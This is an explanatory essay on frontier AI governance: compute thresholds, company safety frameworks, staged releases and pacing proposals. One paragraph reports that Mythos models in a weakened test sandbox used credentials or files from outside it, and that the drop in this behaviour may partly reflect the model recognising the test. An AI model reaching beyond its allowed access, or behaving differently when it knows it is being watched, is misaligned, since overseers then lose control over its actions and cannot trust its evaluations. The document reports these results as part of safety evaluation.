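This would catch the small hacking model in the invented example if someone tested it. Cheap screening of models below the threshold could pick out those worth a full assessment. The drawback is that good test results could never move a large model to a lower tier, whereas Heim and Koessler would let developers drop precautions that tests showed to be unnecessary. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends combining compute with capability evaluations, tiers of duties and exemptions, which would allow corrections in both directions.

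### The strict case: banning large training runs

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The ban would have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval from an international body, which could monitor and pause them. People could keep using existing models, and the parties could make exceptions for purposes such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medicine.

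The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to build one, or to build an AI that can do AI research by itself. Neither amount can be calculated from scaling laws, because they predict loss rather than these abilities and assume fixed algorithms and data. MIRI calls its threshold of 10^24 a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

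MIRI also set the limit low because it expected the treaty to take a year or two to come into force. If training becomes three to six times more efficient each year, then after two years a 10^24 FLOP run would achieve what takes between 9 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today, and developers could legally train models better than DeepSeek-R1. Once in force, the treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, and inspectors would check that monitored runs used only methods that existed beforehand. The limit should therefore correspond to the same level of capability for longer than a threshold in a law that doesn't restrict research.

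The fog argument supports a low limit, but it could justify 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP as well as 10^24. MIRI's figure rests mainly on a judgement that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, so a limit well below them would probably be safe. A lower limit is harder to enforce. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips.

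The main objection is the loss of benefits. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table". Existing models would stay in use, so the loss would be whatever better models could have done. The exceptions would recover part of it, but only in areas the governing body chose to exempt.

### Raising or lowering a threshold

If developers test models above a threshold and find nothing dangerous, regulators have a reason to raise it. Transformer proposes setting the threshold just above the models already known to be safe, testing the next generation, and raising the threshold again if the results are reassuring. Heim and Koessler add that as training gets cheaper, more small companies cross a fixed threshold, which makes the rules more burdensome and oversight more expensive. But more efficient training also makes models below the threshold more capable,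 which is a reason to lower it.

The table shows how strong both pressures are. It starts from Heim and Koessler's estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million. It assumes that efficiency triples every year, which is within the range of the estimates given earlier, and that the price of compute halves every 2.1 years, a rate they cite.

| Years from now | Best model allowed under a fixed line of 10^25, in today's terms | Line needed to keep the same capability | Cost of a run at that lower line |
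|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $7 million |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $1.7 million |
| 2 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $400,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $100,000 |

After two years, a developer could train a model equivalent to one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP today and still be exempt. Lowering the threshold to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would prevent that, but many small companies and university groups could afford a run of that size, and they would all have to comply.

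Regulators can combine test results and efficiency gains in one calculation. Let S be the largest amount of compute at which thorough tests have found no dangerous ability, even in the strongest models. Let g be the yearly efficiency gain and T the number of years until the threshold can next change. Let m be a margin for abilities that the tests missed or that users add after release. Models below the threshold should then stay within the tested range until the next change if:

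threshold = S / (m × g^T)

In a hypothetical example, tests find no dangerous ability in models of up to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the margin is 5. The current threshold is 10^25 FLOP.

| Time until the next change | Threshold if efficiency triples each year | Threshold if it rises sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 years | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |

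With a threefold gain, regulators who can change the threshold every year could double it, while those who can change it only every two years should cut it by a third. Raising a threshold is therefore justified only if today's large models are shown to be harmless and regulators can lower the threshold again quickly.

Evidence for raising a threshold is also harder to get than evidence for lowering it, since one genuine success is enough to lower S. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP turned out to have the ability, the formula with a threefold gain and a yearly review would give a threshold of at most 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold that low would catch so many harmless models that regulators would probably do better to screen for the ability directly.

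The EU is best placed to follow such a rule, since the Commission can act alone. California's Department of Technology must report every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions. New York's first report is due in 2028. In both states the legislature would then have to pass an amendment, so T could easily be two years or more. LawAI recommends that laws provide for regular reviews and give the job of updating to a body with enough information and expertise.

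SB 53's instructions for the review also give the department a reason to raise the threshold. It has to recommend a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of AI development. The largest known run took about five times California's threshold, and frontier compute has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the threshold would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in two years to keep the same distance from the frontier. If training efficiency also tripled each year, a model just below that threshold would be equivalent to one trained today with 2.25 × 10^28 FLOP, or 45 times the compute of the largest known run. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging in SB 53's opening findings that models behind the frontier may come to pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

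The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does much better than capability tests on all three, so California is likely to keep some form of compute threshold even if the figure changes.

### Comparing the costs of the two mistakes

A threshold that is too low makes developers test harmless models, and one that is too high leaves dangerous models untested. If c is the cost of testing a model, h is the damage from a catastrophe, and p is the probability that the test prevents one, the test is worth its cost when:

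p × h > c

Suppose that lowering a threshold would bring in 30 more models a year, that testing each costs $1 million, and that a catastrophe would do $1 billion in damage. A test is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If one in 100 of the added models is dangerous, and testing would prevent a catastrophe in a fifth of those cases, each test has a 0.2% chance of preventing one. The tests would cost $30 million a year and prevent an expected $60 million in damage. If only one in 500 is dangerous, they would prevent an expected $12 million in damage, which is less than they cost.

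Cheap screening could change that result. If a $50,000 screen picked out five of the 30 models for full tests and caught 90% of the dangerous ones, the total cost would be $6.5 million and the expected benefit $10.8 million. Regulators who can require screening can therefore justify a lower threshold than those who must choose between a full assessment and none.

Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties call for a higher threshold follows from the same inequality, because a stricter duty has a higher c. MIRI combines the strictest duty with the lowest threshold because it considers h enormous. Suppose a halt to AI development cost the world $1 trillion a year in lost benefits, and the disaster it might prevent would be as bad as losing $100 trillion. The halt would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of that disaster by more than one percentage point a year. People who value humanity's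 survival much more highly would accept the halt for a far smaller reduction, while those who think superintelligence is unlikely at any achievable level of compute would reject it.

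## Deciding whether to train, release or restrict a model

Compute thresholds determine which models developers have to test. In the United States, the company that trained a model usually decides what to do with it after seeing the test results, following a policy that the company wrote and can change.

### The choices

| Decision | When it makes sense | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | A checkpoint scores well below the pass mark, or safeguards for the next level are ready | The model may cross the threshold before the next test |
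| Release to everyone | The model is below the threshold, even with a margin for error | Users may find better methods than the evaluators did |
| Add safeguards, then release | Filters can tell most harmful requests from ordinary ones | Someone may get past the filters |
| Release to vetted users | The ability helps defenders or researchers as well as attackers | An approved user may misuse the model or lose control of an account |
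| Keep the model internal | No available safeguard is good enough for outside users | Someone may steal the weights, or the model may do damage inside the company |
| Stop training | The model would be dangerous even inside the company | A competitor may build a similar one |

Companies can combine these choices, and they can reverse most of them by tightening a filter or withdrawing access. Publishing a model's weights is the main exception.

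The right choice depends on the kind of danger as well as the test score. Limiting a model to vetted users keeps a hacking tool away from most criminals, but it does little to stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, because the model is already running on the developer's computers.

### From a crossed threshold to an action

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of risk. According to METR's quotation of version 2, a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the date is fixed, OpenAI can't argue that a model adds nothing because rival chatbots already give the same help. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new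 threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. A board committee can overturn it. The framework allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly says it is doing so and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

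Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels so that it has time to investigate before a model reaches one. If a model reaches a level for misuse, then before general release an internal governance body must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. Version 3.0 of the framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research.

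Anthropic's rules have become less automatic. Version 2.2 of its policy required a set standard of safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold, and the company promised to hold the model back or pause training if it couldn't meet that standard. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic now argues for its assessment of the remaining risk in published reports, and it still makes the decision itself. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that building AI safely was impossible. The newer approach lets the company consider more evidence, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed rules to hold the company to.

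In December 2025, before that change, METR found that nine of twelve company policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Meta's policy, for example, requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the policy's critical level if the company can't reduce the risk.

Tests often fail to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies then tend to act as if it has, provided they have safeguards ready. They give up fairly little if this only means adding a filter, but much more at a higher threshold, where no adequate safeguard may exist and the cautious choice is not to release the model. Companies are therefore most tempted to read an ambiguous result favourably at the thresholds where a mistake would do the most harm.

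The EU's Code of Practice tries to limit this by making companies commit in advance. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and decide what they would accept at each tier, with a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, they cannot release the model. But each company proposes its own tiers, so one that defines them too generously could still release a dangerous model.

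### One model released twice: Fable and Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a handful of organisations. In less than three months, the company went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a model of this class to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when someone asks the public version, Fable 5, about certain topics, a weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went at first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current model, released on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while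 organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes.

The system card for the previous version, 5.1, shows how test results led to this split. Mythos 5.1 passed all three virology tests, scoring more than twice the pass mark on one. Anthropic therefore treated it as having reached CB-1, the threshold for helping people make known weapons, and put strong biology safeguards on the public version.

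Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Fable 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the higher threshold for new weapons. The model had passed the automated tests, but Anthropic gave more weight to its expert testers' doubts. Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* adds that, as far as its reviewers knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May. Anthropic therefore made its September judgement with automated tests that had not kept up with its models.

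Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests Anthropic reported. In response, Anthropic chose filters with a wide safety margin, which would block some harmless work. But it let any user have Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, since defenders need to do this too. A test score could show that the model was good at finding flaws, but not whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

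The 5.2 release also depended on how the model behaves. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this fall could come from the model recognising the test, which Mythos 5.2 does more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects strongly to how the system card handles another risk, automated AI research.

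Strict filters can get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, but biologists ran into them more often than most users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring risky fields such as virology and toxicology.

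Suppose that 100 out of a million biology requests are malicious. A strict filter blocks 40,000 requests, including 95 of the malicious ones. A looser filter blocks 6,000, including 90 of the malicious ones. Loosening the filter therefore lets through five more malicious requests and about 34,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the senders of those five requests could do with the answers, so the filter's settings should depend on how capable the model is.

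### Acting without proof: ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and run code for its users. METR notes that earlier that year, the company had described models such as deep research as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It had also placed o3 below the High threshold, despite the model's strong results in virology.

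According to its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability anyway. OpenAI then had to apply the safeguards for that level, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a reasoning model checks them for danger. OpenAI reported that in its tests the classifier caught 96% of the relevant cases and the reasoning model caught 84%. If the reasoning model sees only what the classifier flags, and the two rates multiply, the whole monitor catches about 81%.

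OpenAI could not decide either case from a single score, because it also had to judge how much practical laboratory work would still hold back a novice.

Weeks later, OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models after finding that they remained less capable than o3 in biology and hacking, even with worst-case fine-tuning. Because a monitor on OpenAI's servers can't protect a model that people run themselves, treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not publishing the weights. That would have been a much more restrictive precaution than the one OpenAI took with ChatGPT agent.

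### Slowing down

Companies can also use the evidence to decide how fast to proceed. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and stronger protection for its weights than the company had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei also said that Anthropic would delay general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

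In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. For example, if the delayed model would have made research 6% faster, six weeks without it would lose 42 × 0.06 / 1.06, or about 2.4 days of progress. Lifland thinks the forecasting model used for the actual estimate gives a slightly low result.

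A shorter wait can cause a larger total delay if the company repeats it for every model. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, a 14-day wait sets research back by about 2.3 days, and ten such waits by 23 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate how waiting would affect when superintelligence arrives in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example of a company's accounts, that share is 64%, and they would cap it at 15%.

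| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
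| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months until AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | about a year until an "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates are less independent than they look, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean work with the same group. The model relies on an assumption about how much AI speeds up AI research, which is very uncertain. Its ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact number of days, because a single delay should matter less than a rule that applies to every AI model.

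The number of days is also an incomplete measure of the delay, because Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. If it succeeds, the next model will be safer even if it arrives almost as soon, but the delay will have achieved almost nothing if little improves by January. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its chips for post-training anyway. Outside evaluators with access to the company's training plans could check this, but the public can't.

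On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to guide such decisions. According to The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would restrict how far AI may exceed human ability and would change over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

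A common limit would make careful companies less likely to fall behind, since a company that waits would know its rivals were waiting too. The companies would have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI suggests pretraining loss, but that leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. The agreement would also need someone outside each company to judge its safeguards, because letting companies judge their own is a weakness of the present frameworks.

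Lifland prefers caps on research compute to rules that block models until their safeguards match their abilities. Auditors can measure how a company divides its compute, while experts may disagree for months about whether a safety argument is good enough. But a compute cap applies equally to a company with excellent safeguards and one with none, so it can't replace decisions about individual models.

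### Who can block a release

| Arrangement | Who can block a model | What they need | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company itself | Its own decision | Voluntary, signed in September |
| Bill circulated by Anthropic | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Draft, under revision |
| Amodei's November principles | The government | A finding of unacceptable risk, under a defined process | Proposal |
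| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Grounds for action under the Act | Enforceable since August |

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. An auditor can report that a model is unsafe but can't stop its release. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding.

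*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Capability tests rarely provide that kind of proof. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 probably fell short of CB-2, for example, and a court could hardly treat that result as evidence of imminent catastrophe. Serious doubt, which is a reason to add safeguards under the companies' frameworks, would therefore count in favor of release in court.

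Amodei's November essay goes further than the bill. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei argues that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training or use that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", with a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature.

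The European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, or order its withdrawal or recall, without proving to a court that catastrophe is near. But companies don't need its permission to release a model, so it might not act until people are already using it. Its power over the EU market also gives it little control over a model that an American company uses only internally.

The US government has already affected releases without any of the proposed laws. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's earlier Fable and Mythos models were pulled because of government directives. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says access to Fable 5 later returned. A published process would let outsiders see what evidence the government relied on in such cases and what a company had to change.

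### Too weak, or needlessly slow

Many safety advocates think all of this falls well short. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's draft bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes Amodei's newer position that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits, but still considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, because making the risk very small could take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

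Other people worry more about delay. Amodei thinks a full pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits, including in medicine. Trump has resisted new safety rules, and his adviser David Sacks presented the accord as companies "accepting responsibility", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Amodei called it only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September poll in which 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good.

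How much a delay affects the race with China depends on what slows down. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If all progress at the leading companies stopped for six weeks, that would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's delay takes two or three days off the lead, it uses up less than 2%. Unless the company uses the six weeks badly, critics can't consistently call the same delay trivial for safety and ruinous for competition. A pause of several years would exceed the whole lead, so the case for it depends on whether China would agree to slow down too.
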